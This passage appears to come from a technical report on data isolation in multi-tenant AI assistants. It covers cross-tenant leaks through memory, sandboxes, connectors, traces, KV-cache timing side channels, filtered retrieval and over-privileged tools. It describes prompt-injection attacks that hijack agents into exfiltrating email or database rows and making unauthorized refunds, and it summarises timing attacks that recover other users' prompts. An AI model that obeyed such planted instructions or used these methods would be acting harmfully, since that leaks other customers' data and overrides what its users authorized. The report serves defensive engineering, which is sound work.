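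Merged notes are also hard to clean up without losing other memories. LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues (2026) that Lin and colleagues describe, recorded which parts of a conversation the model could see when it wrote each memory. Deleting a part then made every memory that depended on it unreadable. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarized four turns at a time. The accuracy of answers based on the remaining memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. These figures come from ten test conversations and one small model, but they are good reason for a vendor to keep summaries narrow and, above all, within one tenant.

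An intruder may want to change another tenant's memory as well as read it. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, considers an operator who is logged in for one agent and has guessed or collected the identifier of another agent's memory. Without an ownership check, the operator could approve, delete or merge that memory. The software now acts only if the memory belongs to the agent, and it refuses with the same error whatever the reason, so the error can't confirm a guess. But because all operators share one access credential, the software can't distinguish one organization's operators from another's. Separating the organizations will require individual logins and a list of the agents that each operator may manage.

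### Sessions and code sandboxes

Assistants that write code usually run it in a sandbox, a temporary environment isolated from the rest of the system. If each session has its own sandbox, code that works on Birch's contract can't pass anything to Ana's session directly. But sandboxes often need to share services, such as a source of software packages, and a shared service can carry data from one sandbox to another.

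Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported such a connection in ChatGPT in September 2026 and called it a "shared clipboard". OpenAI had kept the sandboxes off the open internet and routed their requests for packages through one internal server. That server let a sandbox attach short pieces of data, called properties, to stored items. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a sandbox from a different account could read those properties moments later.

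The attack also needed prompt injection, because a shared clipboard doesn't take anyone's data by itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026), the victim had to paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. After that, when the victim sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and in the same turn used the victim's permissions to carry out a task that the attacker had left on the server. In Check Point's demonstration, it fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's session could collect it. *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (medianet, 2026) reports that the only sign was a caption beside the answer, and that ChatGPT logged it only after reading the email.

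For Ana to receive the Birch contract this way, somebody at Alder would have to plant the instruction and get a Birch employee to open it. Birch's session would then make tool calls that its user never asked for, and the shared server would pass the result to Alder. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the server out of service, so data can no longer reach another customer through it. Planted instructions can still send data elsewhere. eSecurity Planet cites ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration by the security company Radware in which an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send the contents of an inbox to an attacker's server.

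The case TechRadar describes was the researchers' own test, though the headline could give the impression that strangers had been reading people's mail. The weakness may still have mattered outside the laboratory. Check Point says that the later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, originated in the same internal service.

The evidence is much thinner for a flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. In a post of September 24, 2026, a Reddit user said that simple misconfigurations had exposed the Rovo sessions of other users and tenants, and that code could be run in them. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) reproduces the post and adds a machine-written analysis based only on that post, without independent confirmation. OffSeq listed no confirmed fix. Atlassian had earlier assured customers that permission checks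 and tenant isolation keep their data from being "exposed across customers", but this general assurance doesn't address the reported flaw.

If the post is accurate, the flaw was worse than the ChatGPT flaw in one respect, because the attacker would not have had to trick anyone at Birch. Code running inside Birch's session could read whatever that session had loaded. The flaw also differed in kind from RovoBlast, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in August. In RovoBlast, a malicious link made Rovo act with the rights of the person who clicked it.

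Someone who sees a stranger's details in an answer may also wonder whether the model made them up. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report to OpenAI through the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd, calls this uncertainty the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem" and describes ChatGPT disclosing personal and health information across users. Bugcrowd lists the report as accepted and fixed, with top priority and a $2,000 reward, so OpenAI seems to have found a real fault, though the account of what leaked is Uzonyi's own. Ana could not settle the question by asking the assistant again, because a model can repeat something it made up. Somebody would have to compare the answer with Birch's contract or with a record of what the software put in the prompt.

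### Connectors

A connector lets an assistant work with another company's product. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The company behind the product runs an MCP server, which receives requests from its customers' assistants and returns the customers' data. If Alder and Birch both used the same project-management product, and Birch kept its contract there, a server that mixed up their requests could send the contract to Ana. The assistant vendor's tenant checks would not help, because the wrong file would arrive in response to a legitimate request.

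Asana, a project-management software company, had an incident of this kind in 2025. On May 1 it released an MCP server, which it describes as a way for AI applications to read its customers' work data, produce reports, and create and manage tasks. In a statement quoted by the security company UpGuard, Asana says it discovered the vulnerability on June 4, took the server down to investigate and then fixed the bug in its code. On June 16 it notified every customer with at least one user of the server. The server was back online on June 17, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025).

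Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that Asana put the number of affected customers at about 1,000. No outside hack was involved. The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files, but only what "the MCP user" had permission to see. This presumably means the user at the firm whose data leaked, since an outsider had no permissions there. If so, a firm whose only MCP user was a junior clerk had less data at risk than one whose chief executive had connected an assistant.

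Asana notified everyone who had used the server, so the figure of 1,000 probably counts customers whose data could have leaked. The number whose data somebody actually saw may be much smaller. Asana asked customers to check their own logs and AI-generated material and to report anything that belonged to another company, which suggests that Asana couldn't tell from its own records who had received what.

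In its quoted statements, Asana attributes the incident to a bug in its code but doesn't explain the bug further. Other companies have offered explanations. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* blames long-lived connections with inadequate session management, and says testers missed the case where several organizations send queries at once. This is plausible, because a server that keeps a connection open has to track which customer the connection belongs to, and a mistake there would rarely appear when testers try one account at a time. But Adversa AI doesn't speak for Asana, so its explanation remains a guess.

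The reported dates of the exposure also differ. Adversa AI counts 34 days, from May 1 to June 3, which fits Asana's account. Pomerium's *Asana's AI connector leak exposed sensitive data across organizations* dates the exposure from June 5 to June 17, although Asana says the server went offline on June 4. Pomerium sells access controls for such connectors, and Asana's account deserves more weight on this point.

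A vendor can test for this type of fault fairly easily, whatever its cause. It can set up two trial organizations, put a distinctive phrase in each one's files, and have both send many queries at the same time. If either phrase appears in the other organization's results, the system is mixing up their requests.

Dify had a weakness in a similar place, its Plugin Daemon, which runs plug-ins. One of the four flaws let attackers reach internal functions of the daemon that should have been closed to them. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could trigger internal calls across tenants. When the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions wrote its analysis, it found that version 1.14.2 had fixed the other three flaws but this one was still unpatched.

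### Logs and traces

To find out why an assistant gave a bad answer, developers need to see what went into it. Tracing software therefore records the question, the retrieved chunks, the full prompt, any tool calls and the answer. When the Birch buyer asks about late deliveries, the trace stores a copy of the relevant contract passage but not the contract's access list.

The passage could then reach Ana indirectly, through routine troubleshooting. She complains about a wrong answer, and Alder's administrator opens the vendor's troubleshooting page. If that page lists recent traces without filtering them by tenant, Birch's questions appear among Alder's, and the administrator may forward one of Birch's to Ana by mistake.

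An attacker can also exploit tracing deliberately. The most severe Dify flaw, according to SC Media's *Four vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data*, was in the tracing system, and SecurityWeek reports its severity score as 9.1 out of 10. Without logging in, an attacker could set up a lasting channel that copied every message and response from any application they could reach. A faulty search leaks a few passages per question, but this channel would have kept delivering other people's conversations until somebody noticed it. Zafran's findings show that the attack was possible but are not evidence that anyone carried it out.

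The traces have to be protected by the same tenant condition as the index. A vendor can also reduce the risk by recording the identifiers of the retrieved chunks instead of their text. An administrator who opens the trace would then fetch each chunk through the normal permission check, which would block access to Birch's contract. However, a chunk may have changed or disappeared since the answer was generated, which makes old mistakes harder to explain.

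### What response times give away

In all of these cases, somebody sees Birch's words. In a timing attack, the attacker doesn't need to see them, and instead infers what another customer sent from how long the server takes to respond. Security researchers call an indirect signal like this response time a side channel.

A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its answer. For every token in the prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores these numbers in a key-value (KV) cache. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored numbers, and the answer starts sooner.

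When tenants share this cache, someone at Alder can guess how a Birch prompt begins, send that text, and time the reply. A fast first token suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text. The attacker then extends the guess and tries again. Even one confirmed guess can be valuable, for example if it reveals that Birch has been asking about ending its contract with a particular supplier.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of three such attacks. PromptPeek recovered users' inputs with 99% success and whole prompts with 95%, using 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch's success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law.

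At those rates, recovering a fifty-token contract clause would take about 5,600 to 15,300 requests. A vendor that limits requests per account might notice, though Chu and colleagues assume an attacker who can spread the work over many accounts. The attacker also has limited time, because stored computation lasted from five minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in the researchers' survey of commercial services.

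Retrieval seemed at first to protect against these attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that a RAG prompt usually starts with something private, such as a user's settings or conversation history, followed by the retrieved chunks. An ordinary cache reuses nothing after the first difference between two prompts, so an attacker who guesses the document correctly but the private opening wrongly gets a reply as slow as if both guesses were wrong. In a test with a 300-token document, a perfect match made the reply 17.68 milliseconds faster. With the wrong opening, the difference was 0.06 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from a server's normal variation.

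That protection is a side effect of how the cache works, and newer software removes it. Popular chunks appear in many prompts at different positions, so some servers now reuse a chunk's stored computation wherever it occurs. They reuse it in fixed-size blocks and recompute the tokens left over at the edges. Sun and colleagues found that the recomputation time depends on the number of leftover tokens, which lets an attacker infer the length of the hidden opening. Their attack, SpliceLeak, uses that length and then tests likely words proposed by a language model. It needed as few as 63 requests per token and recovered up to 100% of the targets when the range of possible contents was limited. A free-form question from Birch would be harder to recover than a standard form with one unknown name.

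Defenses give up some of the speed gained by sharing a cache. The server could delay fast replies to match slow ones, but Chu and colleagues argue that the delay needed would cancel most of the benefit. Giving each user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users, but in their tests it lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

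Separating users prevents them from reusing each other's computation, and how much is lost depends on how much they have in common. In one collection of prompts for many different tasks, Chu and colleagues found that 63.10% of the computation could be reused between users and none within a single user's own requests. In a collection of longer conversations, 9.45% could be reused between users and 31.47% within a single user's requests. A vendor whose customers mostly hold long conversations therefore loses less by separating them.

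Chu and colleagues propose a compromise, SafeKV, which shares only text that looks harmless. It treats each new cache block as private at first. In the background, simple rules look for things like email addresses and phone numbers, a small model screens for less obvious personal information, and a large model decides the doubtful cases. SafeKV shares a block with other users only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if someone reuses it in a suspicious pattern. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the added delay by up to 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

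SafeKV looks mainly for personal information, so it may not protect Birch. A clause that charges 2% a week for late delivery contains no name, address or account number, so the rules would not stop it. An operator can add keywords such as internal project codes. The large model may also recognize a confidential contract, but only if the earlier steps mark the clause as doubtful and pass it on.

For a system with tenants, a simpler rule seems better. The vendor knows which part of each prompt it wrote, so it can share the stored computation for that part with everyone and keep the rest within one tenant. This rule doesn't need a classifier to decide whether a contract is sensitive. It should also require less recomputation than a separate cache for each user, because Alder's employees would still benefit from one another's requests. However, a patient Alder employee might still be able to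 use response times to learn what the HR officers have been asking.

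## Where should retrieval check permissions, and what does the check cost?

Secure retrieval returns a chunk only if its relevance exceeds a threshold and the policy permits the user to have it, but a search ranks chunks only by relevance. Arceo and Narsing call this mismatch the relevance-authorization gap.

The software has to apply the policy as a separate step, because a better search would only find Birch's supply contract more reliably. It can do this before or during the search, between the search and the prompt, or after the model has answered.

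### Three places for the check

Pre-filtering restricts the search to permitted chunks before or during ranking. If the application requests five chunks, Ana gets the five best that she is allowed to read. Post-filtering ranks every chunk in the index, then removes the forbidden ones before they reach the prompt, so Ana gets only those of the five best overall that she is allowed to read.

Post-filtering can be just as safe, because Birch's text never reaches the model, but the results can be much worse. Suppose Birch has stored thirty passages about late deliveries that match Ana's wording better than the clause in Alder's own contract. The search returns five of Birch's passages, the filter removes all five, and the assistant tells Ana that it found nothing. Developers usually fetch extra candidates to avoid this, perhaps 25 to fill five places, but here all 25 would be Birch's. Ana would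 have little reason to suspect the permission check, because Alder's clause would seem to be missing.

Checking permissions after the model has answered is too late. The model has turned the chunks into new sentences that carry no access lists, so the software would have to recognize the content of a forbidden document in different words. The forbidden text may also already be in a trace or in the arguments of a tool call.

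Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested an output filter of this kind on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. The filter removed any text that matched a protected source for eight tokens in a row, and reduced verbatim copying of 20-token passages to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. So a filter that stops the assistant from quoting the pay file could still let it tell Ana what the warehouse manager earns.

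Sometimes the application has to check permissions before it retrieves any results. *Beyond Document Retrieval*, a 2026 paper on assistants that query business databases, gives the case of an ambiguous name. Suppose Ana asks about "the Miller order" and the application asks her to choose from a list of Millers. If the list includes Birch's customers, the check would be late by the paper's standard, even though the application hasn't fetched any orders. The application should use the policy to filter the candidates before showing them to Ana.

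### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing built a test system with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of about 512 tokens on partly overlapping topics. The system had four configurations. The search ran with or without a permission check, which they call gating, and the loop of model responses, searches and tool calls ran either on the server or in the client, the program on the user's side.

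Each configuration received 300 legitimate queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. It also received 90 prompt injections, such as attempts to override the system's instructions or impersonate someone with a different role.

Without gating, 98–100% of the cross-tenant probes returned at least one forbidden chunk. With gating, none did, wherever the loop ran.

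The injections retrieved other tenants' data in 80.0% of attempts with an ungated client, 62.2% with an ungated server, and none with gating. The ungated figures are weak evidence about injection, because Arceo and Narsing attribute those leaks to ordinary relevance ranking. The gated result is more useful. A filter that compares tenant labels doesn't process the wording of a question, so rephrasing the question can't change the filter's decision.

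With zero leaks in 300 probes, the true leakage rate could still be nearly 1% at 95% confidence. If each probe had an independent 1% chance of leaking, all 300 would come back clean about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). For the 90 injections, the true rate could be about 3.3%. Studies in this field often omit such limits. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that 72 reported single figures without confidence intervals, variation between runs or statistical tests.

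A better reason to trust the result is the way the filter works. A correct comparison of labels gives the right answer every time, so leaks should occur only when something the filter relies on goes wrong. Arceo and Narsing state four assumptions:

- The login system assigns each user to the correct tenant.
- Each document receives its owner's label during indexing, and nobody can change the label later.
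- The model may leak anything in its prompt.
- The database correctly applies the filters it receives.

The third is a precaution, but the other three can fail. The test could hardly have exposed a faulty login system, because it used a simple stand-in that matched each access token to a tenant. Permanent labels also suit tenants better than individual users, because Birch's contract will remain Birch's, while permissions inside a firm change and the index's copy of them can become outdated. Arceo and Narsing also exclude timing attacks on shared caches, which no retrieval filter can stop.

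The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the login server took about 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and the policy decision took less than 1. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer through a commercial service and about 450 milliseconds on a rented or owned graphics processor, so users would be unlikely to notice the check.

### When the client can skip the check

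The gated client leaked nothing, but only because it called the gated search as intended. Someone who tampered with the client could make it call the ungated search, and leakage would return to about 100%. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend running the loop on the server, so that the client can choose the question but not the search method.

This costs much more than gating. The median response time for legitimate gated queries rose from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds when the loop moved to the server. With 25 requests at once, the client-side versions handled roughly twice as many queries per second. (The test waited for complete responses. Showing the answer as the model produces it would shorten the wait for the first words.)

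The argument about tampering is an argument against letting clients reach a search service that doesn't check permissions. If the service checks every request against the user's verified identity, a tampered client can't get extra documents by calling it directly, wherever the loop runs. A vendor that can't accept a three-second delay could start with this check. Running the loop on the server would still help protect tools and conversation history, which a search filter doesn't cover.

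### How many good results remain

Post-filtering misses more of the right chunks as the index grows. In another test, Arceo and Narsing used a database that couldn't filter during a search, so the software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. Recall at five (the share of the right chunks retrieved) fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The filter still prevented leaks, but users of the largest index received almost none of the chunks they should have.

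The decline is oddly regular, with recall equal to 100 divided by the number of chunks at every size. Arceo and Narsing don't explain this, but it probably results from how they generated their test data. Real tenants' documents should differ more from each other. If Alder sells furniture and Birch sells machine parts, most of Ana's questions will match Alder's documents anyway, so recall should fall more slowly.

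In every conversation history in Liu's experiment with an assistant's long-term memory, a post-filter that examined 20 candidates retrieved as much permitted material as a permission check before ranking. Each history held at most eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places. Post-filtering is therefore adequate when the candidate list is longer than the number of forbidden items likely to compete for it. An index with many tenants rarely meets that condition.

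Arceo and Narsing also report that gating raised precision, the share of returned chunks that were relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. This gain seems to be an artifact, because a separate index for each tenant, which contains no chunks from other tenants, also scored 0.200. The filter probably left fewer than five results, so a single relevant chunk made up a larger share of them. The order of the results did improve, and a relevant chunk always came first with either gating or separate indexes.

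Liu and colleagues also consider late checks far riskier for security than early ones. They cite an experiment by Namboothiri (2026) in which retrieving first and filtering afterward exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. That result can't hold for all post-filtering, since Arceo and Narsing's version prevented leaks at every index size. The figure may include forbidden chunks that entered the application's memory without reaching the model. Those chunks would still pose a real risk, because careless tracing could record them before the filter removed them.

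### How a graph index searches

Comparing a question with every chunk takes too long in a large index, so databases commonly use a shortcut called a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) explains that permissions interfere with this shortcut.

The graph links each chunk's embedding to some of its near neighbors. Its upper layers contain a few embeddings joined by long links, and its bottom layer contains all of them, joined by short links. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to a neighbor closer to the question. When it can get no closer, it drops to the next layer. At the bottom, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, explores their neighbors, and replaces weaker candidates as it finds better ones. It then returns the *k* best candidates. Developers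 typically set the list's maximum length, called the beam width, to 5 to 10 times *k*.

If the user may read only some of the chunks, forbidden ones take up places in the beam. Han and colleagues measure this with an inflation factor, λ:

λ = ⌈ all chunks in the index ÷ chunks in the index that the user may read ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The search multiplies its beam by λ to find as many permitted candidates as before.

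Suppose the shared index holds 50,000 chunks and Ana may read 500 of them. The application searches for *k* = 5 results with a beam of 10*k*, or 50. If the permitted chunks are evenly spread, that beam will contain half a permitted chunk on average. Here λ = 50,000 ÷ 500 = 100, so the beam must grow from 50 to 5,000 to contain an average of 50 permitted chunks. In Han and colleagues' cost model, the time spent on the bottom layer is proportional to the beam, so that part of the search takes about 100 times as long.

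The database may not allow such a wide beam. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000 as a typical limit in databases like pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. Its formula for recall when the beam is small is the beam multiplied by the permitted share of the index, divided by *k*. With the original beam of 50, Ana's recall would be about 50 × 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.1, meaning she would see about a tenth of the results she should.

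The shortcut isn't worth using for Ana's 500 chunks. Han and colleagues found that, on their hardware, comparing a question with every chunk in a group was faster than searching a graph when the group had fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 chunks. A database that can quickly list Ana's 500 chunks could use the simplest form of pre-filtering, which compares all of them with her question and misses nothing.

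Searching a larger set of permitted chunks still requires a graph, but skipping forbidden chunks during the search may cut off the route to permitted ones. ACORN, an index that Han and colleagues used for comparison, reduces this problem by giving each chunk a longer list of neighbors, so that the permitted chunks stay connected.

### Ways to divide the store

A vendor can also arrange the data so that each search covers fewer chunks that the user may not read. It can build a separate index for each tenant or use namespaces, which are named divisions within one database service. Row-level security keeps everything in one table with a rule such as "return only rows that belong to the current user's tenant". Role-aware partitioning groups chunks that the same roles may read and copies some chunks into several groups.

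| Design | Isolation | Storage | Speed when few chunks are permitted | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index per tenant | Strong if each index has its own credential | No duplicate chunks, but overhead for every index | Fast | Deleting the index removes a whole tenant; user permissions still need a filter |
| Namespace | Depends on whether a credential opens one namespace or all | Usually little overhead | Fast if the service searches each namespace separately | Similar to a separate index |
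| Row-level security | The database applies the rule to every query | One copy | Slow with an ordinary graph index | Takes effect when the permission record changes |
| Role-aware partitions | Mixed partitions still need a filter | 1.4 times a shared index in Zhong and colleagues' best case | Up to 6 times as fast as row-level security in the same case | The system may have to move chunks or redirect searches |

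Alder and Birch have no documents in common, so separate indexes store no more chunks than a shared one. Inside a firm, though, almost every role may read documents such as the staff handbook, so if each role had its own partition, almost every partition would need a copy. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one partition per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much storage as a shared index, and one partition per combination of roles took up to 408 times as much.

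Namespaces are harder to judge because products implement them differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists them alongside built-in tenant objects and partition keys, but a feature's name doesn't show how well it separates tenants. If the assistant's service account can open every namespace, a bug that supplies Birch's name instead of Alder's will expose the contract. Separate indexes that share one credential have the same weakness.

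With row-level security, the database still applies its access rule if a developer forgets the tenant condition in a new feature, provided that the application correctly identifies the user and can't override the rule.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, tried to measure this benefit with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. A system that filtered results in its application code leaked in two of 1,000 queries, while one that filtered inside PostgreSQL leaked in none. Because there were so few leaks and they came from simulated bugs, the test can't show how often application-code filters fail in practice.

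The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print contains an ordinary tenant condition, which a developer could leave out, so it also undercuts their claim that nobody can forget the filter. A rule attached to the table would provide the protection they describe. Their design did save time, though, with a search limited by tenant and category taking a median of 0.46 milliseconds, against 1.77 milliseconds when the software had to combine results from two tables.

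Researchers also differ on whether row-level security filters early or late. Budigi and Sirigiri stress that the database removes forbidden rows before it returns results. Zhong and colleagues class it as post-filtering, because in their PostgreSQL tests the vector search ran first and the security rule removed rows afterward. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the application never receives a forbidden row but the search can still return too few good ones. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector as a database whose recall stays at 1.000 however large the index grows. A buyer should test that claim with realistic permissions before relying on it.

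### Partitions that follow roles

Zhong and colleagues' HoneyBee starts with one partition and repeatedly splits the largest until it reaches a storage limit. Each split moves one or more roles to a new partition and copies any documents that both partitions need. The researchers tested it on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. At a recall of 0.95, HoneyBee was up to six times as fast as row-level security and used 1.4 times as much storage.

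HoneyBee achieved that gain with permissions arranged like a company's departments, where most documents belong to few roles. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. In another test, where users held up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents on average, even a separate partition for every role was hardly faster than row-level security. A firm whose staff can read most of its files would therefore gain little from partitioning.

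Han and colleagues' VEDA divides the data more finely. It sorts chunks into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges blocks within a storage budget. A search starts with the resulting blocks that contain only permitted chunks, then tries the mixed blocks with a normal beam. It widens the beam only if a mixed block might contain a closer match than those already found.

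Across three datasets and several storage budgets, VEDA was 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as HoneyBee. VEDA took 77 to 1,339 seconds to plan the layout for a million chunks, but a simpler version, EffVEDA, took less than 4 seconds and searched nearly as fast. Han et al. and Zhong et al. both used generated permissions, so these gains may be smaller in a firm whose permissions include years of exceptions.

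Partitions that speed up search can complicate revocation. With a filter on a shared index, an administrator changes one permission record and the next search can use it. VEDA's search applies no filter to groups that should contain only permitted chunks. If Alder withdraws a folder from a role, the system has to move the chunks or redirect that role's searches before the change takes effect. HoneyBee can update only the affected partitions, but once Zhong and colleagues had added about five new roles in their test, searches were slower than after a full rebuild. A vendor could reduce the risk of returning revoked chunks by checking the few final results against current permissions, even those from a supposedly safe partition.

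Another approach builds the access policy into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform embeddings differently for each policy, for instance by rotating them, so that a question matches only chunks transformed in the same way. This reduces the need for filters during the search. But changing a chunk's policy would presumably mean transforming its embedding again, which would make the approach better suited to separating tenants than to enforcing permissions that change often.

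### Knowledge graphs need a check at every hop

Some systems follow the vector search with a second search through a knowledge graph, which links documents to the people, companies and products they mention. This second search can return other tenants' documents even when the vector search correctly filtered them out.

Suppose Ana's question retrieves an Alder delivery report that mentions a freight company Birch also uses. The software follows a link from the report to the freight company's entry, then another link to Birch's supply contract, and adds the contract to the prompt. The software applied the tenant filter to the initial search, but not when it followed the links. The freight company appears in both firms' documents, so its entry has no tenant label that could have stopped the software from reaching Birch's contract.

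Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured this on a synthetic collection of 1,000 documents from four tenants. Hybrid retrieval selected at least one forbidden item for the prompt in 95% of 500 queries, even though the queries were harmless and nobody had planted a document. Vector search alone, with its tenant filter, selected none.

The rate depends heavily on how many names the documents share. It was 69.5% when Thornton divided 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron by department, and 8.5% for sections of annual reports from 20 companies. The 95% figure is partly due to the test's design, because Thornton deliberately placed 15 vendors, systems, people, standards and projects in several tenants' documents.

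All the leaks occurred two steps into the graph, where the first step led to a shared name and the second to a forbidden document. When the software checked permissions on every link from a name to a document, leakage fell to zero in all three collections, with negligible delay. A single filter at the end could also keep Birch's contract out of the prompt. But Thornton's graph search collects at most 100 items, and forbidden documents could take up those places before the filter removed them, as in post-filtering.

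The check still depends on correct labels. Thornton reports no leakage with up to 5% of labels wrong, but Liu and colleagues describe such defenses as vulnerable when 5% to 10% are wrong.

Thornton's count also leaves out the entries for shared names, although the prompt includes each entry with up to three of its relations. If one of those relations is that the freight company supplies Birch, Ana learns something about Birch without receiving any of its documents, so a vendor should check permissions on relations as well as documents.

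### When a separate index is worth its cost

A vendor can share the model among tenants if each tenant has its own index and the software builds each prompt from only one tenant's data. This avoids most of the expense of running a complete system for each tenant.

A separate index for each tenant seems best for a vendor with a few large customers. Each index is big enough to justify its overhead, no chunks are duplicated between tenants, and other customers' documents can't crowd out good results. Separate indexes also make it easier to remove a customer who leaves. Removing many embeddings from a shared graph can break its connections and force a rebuild, according to Han and colleagues. Until the rebuild, deleted material may remain recoverable. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which embeddings marked as deleted stayed in HNSW indexes.

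For a vendor with thousands of customers who have a few hundred chunks each, one table with row-level security is a better choice, provided the database can find a tenant's chunks without first searching everybody else's. Thousands of small graphs would be a nuisance to maintain, and direct comparison is faster at that size anyway. The vendor could still give its largest or most sensitive customers their own indexes.

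Inside a firm, a shared index with a permission filter is the sensible starting point. Han and colleagues found that a shared index was more efficient to search than partitions when a user could read a large part of the data. Separating the data can also hide useful material that a user is allowed to see. In Liu's memory experiment, recall at five was 0.233 higher with a permission check than with a separate store for each session. Role-aware partitions are worth considering only if the firm's own tests show that filtered searches are slow or miss permitted documents.

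## How do tool calls exceed what the user authorized?

A search filter can guarantee that a user is allowed to read every chunk in the prompt, but it doesn't control what the assistant does next. The assistant can still make a payment or send a message that the user never authorized.

### Three refunds that Ana did not authorize

Ana is allowed to refund up to $100, and only to the card used for the payment, but the refund tool runs on a service account that has neither limit. Suppose the tool also emails a receipt with a short note, and the model fills in the amount, card, email address and note.

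Ana is allowed to refund up to $100. She means to refund $60 but types $600, and the model passes that amount to the refund tool. The tool runs under a service account without her limit, so it pays the $600. The refund exceeds Ana's authority even though nobody attacked the system.

On Tuesday Ana asks the assistant to summarize a customer's letter. An instruction in the letter leads the model to refund $60 for order 1305 to the card used to pay for it. Ana could have made this refund herself, but it was the letter's writer who decided to make it.

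On Wednesday Ana asks for an ordinary $60 refund. Another letter in the prompt contains an instruction to list other customers' recent orders in the note and email the receipt to the letter writer. Ana is allowed to read those orders and to send receipts, but she did not choose to send the orders to this person.

Only Monday's refund exceeds Ana's access rights. If the tool ran on a delegated token that carried her $100 limit, it would refuse the $600 refund but still make the other two calls. To stop Tuesday's refund, the software would have to check it against what Ana had asked for. To stop Wednesday's email, it would have to check the destination against where she wanted the data to go, or against a rule about where the data may go. Alder's access lists can't supply that rule because they record who may read an order, not where a reader may send it.

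These faults can also occur together, as in the earlier example of a letter that makes the tool pay $5,000 to a stranger's card. Enforcing Ana's limit is enough to stop that payment. But enforcing the user's limits would not have stopped the leaks that researchers found in Copilot and Rovo in 2025 and 2026, because the user was entitled to read the data that an outsider's instruction sent to a place the user hadn't chosen.

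### A tool with more rights than its user

In mid-2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack that exploits excess access rights, using Supabase, a service that hosts databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) recounts their scenario, in which a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, under an account called service_role that bypasses row-level security. Customers write the tickets, so an attacker can put an instruction in one. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the planted text directed the server to pull private data from the database and write it into a text field that the attacker could see.

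The demonstration database had row-level security, but the rules didn't apply to the account that the tool used. Listing tickets requires permission to read only one table. If the tool's account had been limited to that table, the same instruction could have exposed other customers' tickets but nothing else.

The developer in this scenario may well have been allowed to read the whole database. If so, the tool had more access than the task needed and far more than the attacker had, but no more than the developer had. If Ana used the same setup, the tool would also have more access than she does. General Analysis staged the attack, so it is not evidence that anyone lost data this way.

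Attackers could exploit a flaw in the AI agents of ServiceNow, which sells software for handling companies' internal requests, without planting any text. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported it in October 2025. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow warned that the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, "could enable an unauthenticated user to impersonate another user" and do whatever that user is entitled to do. ServiceNow scored it 9.3 out of 10. On October 30 it updated most of the copies it hosts, and it also supplied the fix to customers who run their own. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

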